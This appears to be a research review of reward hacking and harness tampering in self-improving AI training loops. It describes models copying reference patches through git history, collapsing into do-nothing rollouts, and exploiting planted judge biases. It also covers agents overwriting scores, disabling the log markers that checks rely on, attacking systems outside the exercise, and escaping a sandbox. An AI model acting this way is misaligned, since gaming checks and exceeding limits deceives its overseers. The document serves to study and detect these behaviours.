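Nobody can apply the rule exactly to a coding agent. The agent's states are all the possible histories of text and tool results, and the angle is unknown, though expert checks of the agent's work could help estimate it. Revising the harness makes the problem harder because new reward code changes the proxy's direction and new tools change the shape of the solid, so an estimate from one round may be wrong in the next. The slowdown also becomes a less reliable warning, since an edit that opens a new exploit can make the score rise quickly again.

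### What the score leaves out

The geometry doesn't identify which parts of the work will suffer. For that, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, borrow a model from economics, in which workers paid for measurable tasks neglect the tasks that are hard to measure. They start from five axioms and add a separate assumption about behaviour. Real training loops meet some of these premises better than others:

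1. **Quality has at least two dimensions.** Software repair clearly meets this. A patch has to fix the fault, leave other features working and be maintainable.
2. **The evaluation covers fewer dimensions than there are.** Test suites and lists of scoring criteria both leave things out. Wang and Huang accept that formal verification could be an exception.
3. **The agent's effort responds to the evaluation.** GRPO exists to make this true, although dead groups produce no response.
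4. **Effort is finite.** Limits on tokens and turns ensure this.
5. **Tools interact.** With $T$ tools, quality has at least $T + \alpha T(T-1)/2$ dimensions, where $\alpha$ is the share of tool pairs that interact in a way that matters. This is plausible for coding agents, but Wang and Huang give no estimate of $\alpha$.
6. **The agent behaves as if it were maximising a weighted sum.** A measured dimension has weight $\lambda r + (1-\lambda)w$ and an unmeasured one has weight $(1-\lambda)w$. Here $w$ is the dimension's true importance, $r$ is its weight in the evaluation, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is how far the evaluation drives the agent. This is the most doubtful premise, since training may change $\lambda$ and the agent may not behave so consistently.

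The model also assumes that extra effort on any dimension has diminishing returns. From the first four axioms and the assumption about behaviour, Wang and Huang prove that the agent puts too little effort into the unmeasured dimensions and that the true value of its work is lower than it could be. Effort shifts away from the unmeasured dimensions because the evaluation adds weight to all the others.

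The theorem sets no minimum for the loss. Suppose two dimensions are equally important but only one is measured, and each is worth the square root of the effort spent on it. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $r = w = 1$, the agent gives the measured dimension a weight of 1 and the unmeasured one a weight of 0.5. It therefore divides its effort 80 to 20, when the ideal is 50 to 50. The true value is 1.34 instead of 1.41, a 5% loss that a developer might accept.

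A second result, based on the axiom about tools, applies directly to loops that add tools. The number of dimensions grows with the square of the number of tools, so the share the evaluation covers falls towards zero unless evaluation effort grows just as fast. For example, if every pair of tools interacts and developers write two checks per tool, 5 tools give 10 checks for 15 dimensions, while 20 tools give 40 checks for 210 dimensions.

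Wang and Huang's proof doesn't establish their further conclusion that hacking becomes more severe without bound as tools multiply. It relies on distortion rising as coverage falls, which the earlier result doesn't show. With many equally important dimensions and the same numbers as above, the loss is 5.7% when the evaluation covers a third of the dimensions and 0.5% when it covers one in a hundred. The loss is smaller in the second case because the agent has fewer measured dimensions to divert effort to. It would be larger if the evaluation weighted those few very heavily.

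Two further assumptions limit what the model can explain. First, every dimension has positive true importance, so effort spent on a measured dimension is always worth something. That fits an agent that passes the tests but neglects readability better than one that copies a published fix. Second, the evaluation is fixed, whereas EvoTrainer revises its training reward and HarnessRL revises its criteria. Wang and Huang conjecture that, above some threshold of capability, an agent begins to weaken its own evaluation by producing work that is harder to assess, but this doesn't include edits to the evaluator's code.

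### When the loop also chooses the harness

A simpler model, purely illustrative, can include worthless effort and a changing harness. An agent has one unit of effort, which it splits between real work $x$ and exploitation $y = 1 - x$. The true value of its output is $\sqrt{x}$, and its score is

$$\sqrt{x} + k\sqrt{y}$$

where $k$ measures how well exploitation pays under the current harness. At the highest score, moving a little effort from one activity to the other makes no difference, which means that $1/\sqrt{x} = k/\sqrt{1-x}$. The solution is $x = 1/(1+k^2)$.

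| $k$ | Effort on real work | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 2.24 | 0.45 |

The split that maximises the score yields a score of $\sqrt{1+k^2}$ and a true value of $1/\sqrt{1+k^2}$, so the true value falls by the same factor as the score rises.

A fixed harness keeps $k$ constant, which limits the damage. With $k = 1$, training moves the policy to an even split and stops there, at a true value of 0.71. A loop that selects harnesses by score removes this limit. Suppose the loop tries a policy at the even split under a harness with $k = 2$. The score rises from 1.41 to 2.12 before the policy changes, so the loop promotes the harness. Training then shifts the policy to the new best split, which raises the score to 2.24 and lowers the true value to 0.45. Training under a later harness with $k = 3$ would lower the true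 value to 0.32.

Genuine improvements can score lower than edits like these. A harness that makes real work 50% more productive and allows no exploitation has a score and a true value of 1.5, which is still below the score of the harness with $k = 2$.

An edit can raise $k$ without changing the evaluator. In the pytest example, giving the agent internet access does this by letting it look up the published fix. Keeping the verifier unchanged, as HarnessX does, therefore blocks only some of the ways exploitation can become more rewarding.

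In the example, the spiral cannot start if the policy never exploits, because such a policy scores 1 under every value of $k$ and selecting by score does not favour a leaky harness. If the policy exploits even occasionally, selecting by score does favour one. How often the spiral starts in practice depends on factors the model omits, including whether leaky edits appear among the candidates and whether anything catches the exploits.

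### Evidence from trained models

How fast an exploit spreads depends partly on how common it is at the start. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a behaviour's growth under GRPO with a formula from population genetics. In each batch, training strengthens the behaviour in proportion to its share of rollouts multiplied by its average advantage. Across 318 training runs, predictions made before reinforcement learning matched the later gains more closely when they used both the behaviour's starting share and its advantage than when they used the starting share alone.

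The formula gives rare exploits a worryingly large push for their frequency. Suppose a share $p$ of a large group of rollouts uses an exploit and earns a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. The exploit's advantage is then $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, and its share times its advantage is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. This product is 0.10 for an exploit in 1% of rollouts and 0.50 for one in half of them, so an exploit that is 50 times rarer gets a push only five times weaker. The formula takes the reward and the starting share as given, but a harness edit can change either.

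A comparison of two related models suggests that reinforcement learning can increase exploitation. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models multi-step jobs, such as extracting records from a large log, in a sandbox with a command line and Python. The jobs can be solved honestly or through shortcuts, such as using a file of precomputed answers that the instructions don't mention. A grader outside the sandbox recomputes the correct results, and rules identify exploits from the run logs, so a run can count as both correct and exploitative.

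DeepSeek-V3 exploited a shortcut in 0.6% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 13.9%. The two share an architecture and pretraining, but V3 then learned mainly from example responses, while R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning. The gap therefore reflects all of their later training, as Thaman acknowledges. R1-Zero's lack of good examples to imitate could explain some of the gap. Reinforcement learning also doesn't always leave a high exploit rate. Thaman describes this training as typical for tool-using models, and one of those tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had a rate of 0%.

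The samples are also small. Each model attempted 40 separate tasks and 35 chains of up to seven tasks. If every task in a chain counts separately, that makes 180 attempts, and the two percentages correspond to 1 and 25 exploits. Chance could not plausibly explain a gap that wide if the attempts were independent, but tasks in the same chain are not independent.

All these models had finished training, and no loop was revising their harness. The result closest to a co-evolving loop comes from changing the environment instead of the model. Thaman removed some of the opportunities to exploit, such as the folder of precomputed answers, and the exploit rate fell by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7% in relative terms, with no loss of task success. So a harness edit can change how much the same policy exploits. But Thaman chose these edits to reduce exploitation, so the experiment doesn't show how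 often an editor guided by scores would increase it.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes is rewarded by the grader, the process that scores its output. To measure this, they trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other's implied the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

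| Checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewards completion | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the copies grew from 16 to 78 points over the training run. A similar trend of varying strength appeared across 14 coding evaluations, where the supposed preferences were mostly trivial, such as for double quotation marks. When the documents described a conflict between two authorities, neither of them a grader, the results changed comparatively little. Højmark and colleagues also tested versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model, that others had trained specifically to cheat on tests. These versions shifted towards the grader's preference by 86 points on average, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

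The o3 checkpoints all come from one training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, a course project from December 2026, vigji tried the method on published checkpoints of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find a rise in reward-seeking. The rise may therefore depend on the model or on how it was trained.

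The o3 experiment changed the model's belief about its grader, whereas a loop like EvoTrainer changes the reward code itself. A reward-seeking policy might adjust to each revision as soon as it could work out what the new code rewards. This is a guess, but Højmark and colleagues report one suggestive case, in which an o3 checkpoint found a grading file in its sandbox and added unrelated code because the file checked for it. A harness edit that exposed the reward code would create the same opportunity.

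Variety in training may also encourage reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to grow because working out what the grader rewards is a strategy that succeeds in many environments. Using a toy mathematical model, *Physics of RL* finds that enough variety can make reward-seeking dominate even when it is very rare at the start. CoHARL trains one policy across up to eight harnesses, which adds a kind of variety, but if they all share one evaluator, the policy might learn that evaluator's particular flaws instead.

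*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring the training pressures that make a model's traits more or less common, and tests it on several models and reinforcement learning set-ups. The framework concerns the model's traits, but in a co-evolving loop the harness is also under selection, and each harness edit that survives can change the pressures on the model in the next round.

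## How trained policies have gamed their scores

EvoTrainer's rejected branches provide the most detailed records of gamed scores in a co-evolving loop. Chen and colleagues kept 20 rejected candidates as evidence, alongside 33 versions on the promoted paths. They describe three software-repair episodes in enough detail to compare the score with the policy's behavior. In one, the policy copied answers. In another, the score rose while the rollouts became long and repetitive. An attempt to fix this led to the third, in which the correctness reward rose as the policy stopped repairing anything.

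### Copying the repair from the project's history

Programmers usually store a project in Git, a tool that records every change to the code. In the first SWE-9B environment, those records exposed the reference patches, the known correct repairs. The policy could list old changes with `git log` and display one with `git show`.

Version 1 rewarded the policy only for correctness, which hidden tests measured. The policy used Git commands to find reference patches, which raised its score from the 31.04% it would have scored without cheating to 48.80%. The untrained model had scored 30.19%, so only 0.85 points of the 18.61-point gain were real.

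The hidden tests worked properly. A reference patch passes them by design, so stricter tests would also have passed the copied repairs. The copying was discovered because the harness also monitored behaviour, and it found unusual Git commands and a late jump in response length. The jump suggests that the policy learned to copy during training, though Chen and colleagues don't report how often it ran the commands at each stage. They list the two scores as evaluations of version 1 under two conditions and mention no new training run between them. If both scores come from the same weights, this round of training taught the policy very little about repairing software.

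The false score is 10.64 points above the 38.16% of version 8, the best legitimate version. Version 8 had improved on the untrained model by 7.97 points, so an honest version would have needed more than twice that improvement to overtake version 1. What a score-only loop would have done next depends on whether anyone closed the leak:

- If someone closes the leak but the old score stays on record, the loop rejects every honest successor, including version 8.
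- If nobody closes the leak, later versions can copy too. Selection then favours whichever recipe makes the policy copy most reliably, and a better method of repair helps only on tasks where copying fails.

A loop that never looks at rollouts is more likely to end up in the second situation. The comparison between versions also looks fair there, because they all run in the same environment. Neither outcome happened. AutoResearch, the score-only loop, finished far below 48.80%, so it presumably ran in the cleaned environment.

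### A higher score from worse rollouts

The second episode comes from the smaller 4-billion-parameter model. Its rollouts became very long and repetitive while its validation score still looked competitive. Chen and colleagues call this pattern the Echo Trap, a term from earlier work on training agents.

| | Step 0 | Step 75 | Step 125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaped training reward | 0.59 | – | 0.45 |
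| Tasks solved | – | 29.71% | 33.28% |
| Average turns per rollout | 35.7 | 36–37 | 76.3 |
| Rollouts over 70 turns | 7.8% | – | 60.7% |
| Degenerate rollouts caught by the filter | 23 | – | 194 |

The filter catches rollouts that give up within three turns without editing anything, that make no edit and get no correctness reward, or that run past 60 turns without getting a correctness reward. Chen and colleagues rejected the branch because of this change in behaviour, even though its score had risen by 3.57 points in 50 steps.

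This was probably degeneration hidden by a rising validation score rather than reward hacking. A policy that hacks its reward gets more of it, but here the training reward fell by about a quarter. The loop uses the validation score to compare versions, and that score has no direct effect on the weights. There is also no sign that the solved tasks were fake. Judging by the hidden tests, the policy produced more working repairs at step 125 than at step 75, though it took about twice as many turns per attempt.

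That makes the decision to reject the branch more debatable than in the Git case. The branch scored 33.28%, higher than both the version that Chen and colleagues eventually kept (31.49%) and the best human-engineered recipe (31.17%). Their records for the branch end at step 125, so they don't show whether its score fell later. The eightfold rise in degenerate rollouts is a good reason not to continue training from that checkpoint, but a weaker reason not to use it as it stands, unless the extra turns cost too much.

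The harness may have contributed to both trends. The score counts only valid executions, so it excludes infrastructure failures. If longer rollouts caused more of those failures, especially on hard tasks, the percentage could rise without any improvement in the policy. Chen and colleagues don't report how many executions they excluded. The filter may also have contributed to the long rollouts. In competitive programming, EvoTrainer's final recipe excludes truncated and overlong attempts when it calculates advantages. If the software-repair filter did the same, long failures would have received no negative advantage, and training would have done little to discourage them.

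### A penalty for long rollouts

After the Echo Trap, EvoTrainer tested three further branches of the 4B model. Two of them multiplied the correctness reward by an efficiency factor:

$$1 - 0.3 \times \frac{\text{turns}}{\text{maximum turns}}$$

The factor is 0.7 for a rollout that uses every available turn and close to 1 for a very short one. It multiplies the correctness reward, so a short rollout with no correctness reward gets nothing, whereas an added bonus for brevity would still reward it. But many failed attempts in these branches got partial credit, so this protection didn't apply to them.

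Branch v9 applied the efficiency factor to a staircase reward, which rises in steps, and branch v11 applied it to a continuous reward. Branch v10, the control, used the continuous reward without the factor. Chen and colleagues don't give the maximum number of turns, so the last column below assumes 100. Each value in that column is an approximation, calculated by multiplying the average correctness reward by the efficiency factor for the average length.

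| Branch | Step | Tasks solved | Correctness reward | Average turns | Dead groups | Approximate shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v11 (continuous, with factor) | 0 | 24.7% | 0.834 | 36.5 | 27.3% | 0.74 |
| | 50 | 19.2% | 0.892 | 6.2 | 37.7% | 0.88 |
| | 100 | 17.7% | 0.892 | 4.2 | 39.0% | 0.88 |
| | 175 | 0.0% | 0.910 | 1.0 | 97.4% | 0.91 |
| v10 (continuous, no factor) | 0 | 23.5% | 0.821 | 36.8 | 20.8% | 0.82 |
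| | 150 | 29.5% | 0.860 | 44.2 | 26.0% | 0.86 |
| | 350 | 26.5% | 0.894 | 39.0 | 41.6% | 0.89 |
| v9 (staircase, with factor) | 0 | 21.3% | 0.537 | 36.7 | 19.5% | 0.48 |
| | 50 | 18.0% | 0.572 | 7.3 | 58.4% | 0.56 |
| | 150 | 0.0% | 0.495 | 1.0 | 100.0% | 0.49 |

In v11, the shaped reward rose from about 0.74 to 0.91 while the share of solved tasks fell from 24.7% to zero. By the end, a typical rollout lasted one turn. The efficiency factor explains only part of the rise, because the correctness reward also rose from 0.834 to 0.910.

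Chen and colleagues don't explain how a policy that solves nothing can earn 0.91 for correctness. The most likely explanation, though it is an inference, is that the continuous reward was the share of all tests passed. An agent that stopped immediately and changed nothing would then still get credit for every test that already passes on the broken code. But they describe the hidden tests as ones that fail before the repair and pass after it. Untouched code would fail all of these, so the explanation only works if the training reward also counted other tests.

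If it is right, doing nothing scored higher than trying and failing. Suppose each solved task in v11 earned a full correctness reward of 1. The failed attempts at step 0 must then have averaged (0.834 − 0.247)/0.753, or about 0.78, well below the 0.91 for doing nothing, presumably because some of them broke working code. Because of the efficiency factor, even a correct repair could score lower than doing nothing. With a cap of 100 turns, a correct repair that took 36.5 turns would earn 0.89, and only repairs shorter than about 31 turns would earn more than 0.91. With a cap of 200 turns, that threshold would be about 61 turns.

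The control branch had the same partial credit, so stopping at once should have scored higher than the average attempt there too. Its policy didn't learn to do this in 350 steps. Rollouts stayed at around 40 turns, and the share of solved tasks ended three points higher than it began. Partial credit made inactivity rewarding, but the efficiency factor seems to have led the policy to it.

GRPO helps explain why such a mild penalty had such a large effect. If four rollouts have the same correctness reward and take 30, 35, 40 and 45 turns, their rewards differ only through the efficiency factor. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, their advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The coefficient cancels out, as the size of EvoTrainer's small bonuses can, so 0.03 would have the same effect as 0.3 unless a filter removed the group. Whenever the attempts at a task are about equally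 good or bad, length alone determines which ones training reinforces.

Branch v9 collapsed in the same way but is a less clear case of hacking. By the same estimate, shortening its rollouts raised the shaped reward from 0.48 to 0.56 in the first 50 steps, but the reward fell back to 0.49 as the policy moved to one-turn rollouts. By step 150 every group was dead, so the reward could no longer push the policy back toward longer rollouts.

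Each branch is one training run, so small differences between checkpoints mean little. But the collapse is far too large to be noise, and it happened twice with the factor and not without it. Unlike the Git leak, which was already in the environment, this exploit came from the loop's own revision of the reward. Within 50 steps, the policy had cut its rollouts from 36.5 turns to 6.2.

### When the evaluator is a language model

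For tasks such as writing an essay or answering a medical question, developers often replace tests with a judge model and a rubric, or list of criteria. The judge may also give higher scores for qualities that aren't in the rubric, such as length or flattery. Researchers have reported policies exploiting this in ordinary training, but the exploitation is hard to study there because nobody knows the true quality of each response or when the exploitation began.

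CHERRL is a test environment that gets round this by planting a known preference in the judge. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use two judges for every response. The first scores it against the rubric, and the second looks only for one irrelevant feature. The policy's reward is

$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{unbiased}} + 0.5\,b$$

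where $b$ is 1 if the response contains the feature and 0 if it doesn't. Because the two parts remain separate in the records, the researchers can see how much of a rising reward comes from the planted preference. If 60% of responses contain the feature, for example, the average reward is 0.30 higher than the average clean score.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two datasets: VerInstruct, which tests instruction following, and HealthBench, which contains medical questions. Both judges were copies of Qwen3.5-27B. Pairing each dataset with each of four features gave eight settings. The features were particular words (lexical bias), a particular layout (format), phrases of blessing (tone) and the model's praise of its own answer (self-praise).

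Hacking appeared in six of them, where the biased reward kept rising while the clean score levelled off or fell. The exceptions were blessing phrases on VerInstruct and the special layout on HealthBench, perhaps because such responses were too rare there for the policy to find the bonus in the time available.

Wang and colleagues dated the start of hacking to the first step at which two smoothed measures both passed their thresholds. The measures were the gap between the biased and clean rewards and the share of high-scoring responses that contained the feature. The researchers tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the step that came up most often.

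| Planted preference | Training data | Odds ratio in the first 60 steps | Onset of hacking (step) | Benchmark score after training | Score after training without the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 | 33.3 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 | 47.4 |
| Format | VerInstruct | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 | 33.3 |
| Lexical | HealthBench | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 | 47.4 |
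| Tone | HealthBench | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 | 47.4 |
| Lexical | VerInstruct | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 | 33.3 |

The benchmark for the VerInstruct models is IFBench, a separate test of instruction following. The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in successful and unsuccessful responses before hacking began. A ratio of 0.53 means the odds of finding self-praise in a successful response were about half those in an unsuccessful one.

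Features with lower odds ratios generally took longer to spread. Wang and colleagues suggest that ordinary training reinforces a feature that tends to accompany good answers, so the policy soon encounters the bonus, while the clean part of the reward discourages a feature that tends to accompany bad ones. This fits the idea that a behaviour's growth depends on both its starting share and its average advantage. But the pattern comes from six runs, and the feature with the highest odds ratio was only the third to spread.

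How quickly a policy exploits a feature after the onset seems to depend on whether it can produce that feature. When simply asked for each feature, Qwen3-4B produced the special words every time, the blessings in 98.67% of trials, self-praise in 95% and the layout in only 66%. The layout was also the only feature that didn't spread rapidly in the 100 steps after its onset. It took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of responses, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0.

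Self-praise was among the last biases to take hold, and it did the most damage on both datasets. A developer who checked only the first 400 steps would have seen nothing wrong. The policy trained with this bias scored 9.6 points lower on IFBench and 11.3 points lower on HealthBench than the one trained without a bias, and on both it scored below the untrained model. On HealthBench, the policies trained with the lexical and tone biases gained less from training but still scored slightly above the untrained model.

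A second benchmark might not have exposed the problem. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares pairs of answers, the self-praising model trained on VerInstruct scored 10.5, and the model trained without a bias scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the learned habits also raised the scores given by Arena-Hard's judge. If so, a different judge with similar preferences isn't an independent check.

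They also built a detector, an AI agent that searches the training log for the onset of hacking. It can read the prompts, responses, rubrics and total scores but not the separate parts of the reward. It compares early and late responses, looks for a pattern that has become more common, and narrows down when the change began. The best version found hacking in all six runs and misdated its onset by 20 steps on average. Most of that error came from the slow-growing format bias, whose onset is hard to define. Claude Code, a general coding agent, also found hacking in every run but dated it less accurately. Two simpler monitors that examined one step at a time missed three of the six runs. The comparison includes only runs in which hacking occurred, so it does not measure how often the detectors raise false alarms.

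The planted preferences are more clear-cut than any in a real judge, and the bonus is very large. In their odds-ratio analysis, Wang and colleagues count a response as successful if its clean score is above 0.5, so the feature alone is worth as much as a borderline success. The "clean" judge is also a language model with unknown preferences of its own. The results are still relevant to a loop such as HarnessRL, which rewrites its rubrics but keeps the same judge, because a preference in the judge rather than the rubric could survive every revision.

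### How often current models cheat

All these policies were small models in training. Published figures for frontier models, the most capable available, measure finished products on fixed tests, and they vary widely. In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) reported for TechRadar that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan. Its reward hacking benchmark covers 20 models and gives the share of runs in which each model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

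| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The figures for the Claude, Grok, open-weight and Gemini 3.8 models come from Faisal's (2026) account of the results, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest cheating rates. Progress within model families also seems real. Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Opus 5, and the Gemini 4 models all cheated far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. The exact order among the lowest rates is less certain, because the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

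Gray Swan defines cheating broadly. According to Faisal, its benchmark counts tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines the goal, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. The deletion was harmful and careless, but it has little to do with exploiting a flawed test suite. Gray Swan pays for its public evaluations itself but also sells private ones to AI developers.

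A second benchmark gives higher rates for the same Claude models. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Fable 5.2 on honeypots, which are tasks with a planted opportunity to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, although Gray Swan's results show identical rates for the two models. Almost all of Fable's cheating came from two environments.

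In one honeypot, Fable's cheating rate dropped from 34% to 7% when peralice added a line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous model, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. A low rate on a recognisable test may therefore partly reflect the model's ability to recognise tests. peralice calls the work very tentative, since it took only a couple of days and the comparison uses a single environment. Fable also cheated on an ordinary coding task with an exploitable grader, which suggests that its low honeypot rate doesn't carry over to every kind of flaw.

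Cheating rates were higher on cybersecurity tasks earlier in 2026. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute published results from tests in which five models had to find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated system. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked, according to Constantin (2026) in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. GPT-5.4 attempted to cheat in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%, according to 茄子 (2026) in *最新安全评估报告*, a report for the Chinese technology site Zhidongxi. The models searched the internet for published solutions, attacked systems outside the exercise, and probed the evaluation software for answers.

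These rates count attempts, but selection depends on how much cheating changes the score. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, measured this with 22 models on 23 tasks from Cybench, another cybersecurity benchmark. On average, the models passed 41.5% of tasks, but only 26.1% without cheating, so 37.1% of passes involved cheating. Some models' scores were up to five times their honest solve rate. Earlier audits of Cybench results had found far less cheating; the US standards agency NIST reported it in 0.3% of logs.

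Explicit instructions reduced cheating but did not eliminate it. The strictest prompt Kouremetis tried listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. It cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more often under an anti-cheating prompt. Cheating also shifted from searching the web to probing the evaluation infrastructure. In a training loop, that shift would be for the worse because the infrastructure is part of the harness.

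Some of the disagreement between these studies comes from how they identify cheating. Efroni (2026) points out in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that most measurements depend on human inspection or AI judges, which can both be unreliable. The benchmark instead plants exploits in command-line and coding tasks so that a program can detect their use. This gives dependable counts for the planted exploits, but a policy might still find others.

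The most serious recent incident occurred in July 2026. Faisal recounts that OpenAI agents taking part in ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, escaped from their offline sandbox and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board as they looked for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

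In the loops described earlier, frontier models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.7 mostly edit the harness, while much smaller models learn the task. The frontier models' cheating rates on break-in exercises are weak evidence of how often they would propose an edit that games the score, though selection by score would favour such edits even if they were rare.

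## Harness edits that inflate the score

A single edit to the harness affects every later rollout, including the honest ones, whereas a policy that exploits its score has to repeat the exploit in each rollout. In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a large, mostly harmless harness change in which two lines overwrite the overall accuracy with 1.0 just before the program saves it. The agent is no better at any task, and its tests may have run correctly. But a loop that reads the saved figure will rank this version at least as high as any honest version, and if the loop selects it, the next version will start from its code.

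The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), a system in which a coding agent rewrites its own code, produced a similar edit without anyone planting it. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a case in which the agent was supposed to stop hallucinating tool use, or claiming to have run tools when it hadn't. The checking code relied on markers of tool use in the logs. One version stopped logging the markers, although it had been told not to, which bypassed the check and earned a high score without solving the problem. Such hacking was more frequent when the agent could see the checking functions.

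### Five roles and seven obligations

Wang and colleagues classify a bad edit by the harness operation that goes wrong and the obligation it breaks. They call the five operations described earlier (execution, evaluation, selection, recording and propagation) functional roles.

The seven obligations should hold in any of these roles. The examples in the table are invented, except for the false accuracy.

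| Obligation | Condition | An edit that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement validity | A measurement supports the conclusion drawn from it | Scoring a repair by whether the patch applies cleanly |
| Representational fidelity | A record matches what it represents | Saving an accuracy of 1.0 whatever the tests found |
| Procedural integrity | A computation or decision follows its set procedure | Rerunning failed tasks until they pass |
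| Authorisation and access | Actions stay within permitted boundaries | Reading the held-out answers |
| Protected artifacts and state | A protected object keeps its contents | Rewriting the hidden tests |
| Provenance | Each item has the right source and version | Giving a new version its parent's score |
| Completeness | Every required item is present | Leaving timed-out tasks out of the average |

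The two-line edit is a recording failure that breaks representational fidelity. If an edit instead reached the same score of 1.0 by leaving failed tasks out of the average, it would be an evaluation failure that breaks completeness. Recomputing the accuracy from the stored task results reveals the false record, but it reveals the missing tasks only if the person checking knows how many tasks there should be.

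Both labels depend on observable differences between the old and new harnesses, not on the editing model's intent or whether the edit raised the score.

### Testing auditors on planted edits

Real harness changes don't come with verified labels, so Wang and colleagues planted edits in recorded changes from the systems DGM, HyperAgents and AFlow. GPT 5.6 Sol wrote one to five pairs of edits for each change. Both edits in a pair are at the same location and seem to serve the same purpose, but only one breaks an obligation.

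The auditor sees the whole change and the earlier versions of the affected files. In the classification task, it judges lines that the researchers point out. In the localisation task, which is closer to real auditing, it has to find the bad lines itself.

| Auditor | Classification accuracy | Planted tampering found | Benign controls flagged | Cost of localisation run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 84.2% | 9.4% | $169 |
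| GPT 5.6 Luna | 89.6% | 74.9% | 6.3% | $8 |
| GPT 5.6 Terra | 89.1% | 79.0% | 6.2% | $93 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 87.6% | 86.7% | 9.3% | $244 |
| Grok 4.6 | 83.6% | 59.8% | 3.2% | $120 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 56.0% | 24.8% | 0.2% | $15 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, fine-tuned | 53.5% | 83.4% | 81.2% | $4 |

The fine-tuned Qwen model found most of the tampering only because it flagged nearly everything. Even the best auditors often gave the wrong explanation. In localisation, Opus 5 identified the right functional role for 53.3% of planted edits and the right obligation for 55.2%, with missed edits counted as errors.

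Sol found the most tampering, but it had also written the edits. Because Sol wrote the benign edit in each pair too, an auditor couldn't identify tampering by Sol's coding style. Sol may still have found it easier to recognize the kinds of tampering it writes. Opus 5, from a different developer, did almost as well, so familiarity probably isn't the main explanation. It is less certain that natural tampering resembles these examples, because Sol was instructed to break a specific obligation, whereas many real edits are likely to be accidental or borderline.

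### How much tampering is there in real runs?

Wang and colleagues then ran Luna, the cheapest of the strong auditors, on published records from five systems. Four of them, ADAS, AFlow, DGM and HyperAgents, revise agent code or workflows. The fifth, ScientistOne, is an automated research system that edits its workspace but doesn't evolve its own harness.

| System | Iterations with a finding | Findings per iteration | Harmless edits per iteration that would give the same rate |
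|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | 29 |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 20 |
| DGM | 63.1% | 1.18 | 15 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 5 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 3 |

As a check on the other columns, the last column gives the approximate number of harmless edits per iteration at which false findings alone would produce the observed rate. Luna flagged 6.3% of the benign controls. If an iteration contained ten harmless edits, each with an independent 6.3% chance of a flag, the chance of at least one false finding would be 1 − 0.937¹⁰, or 48%. Real changes often contain many edits across several files, so the numbers in the column could be realistic. They also suggest that the systems' rates may differ partly because some systems make larger changes than others.

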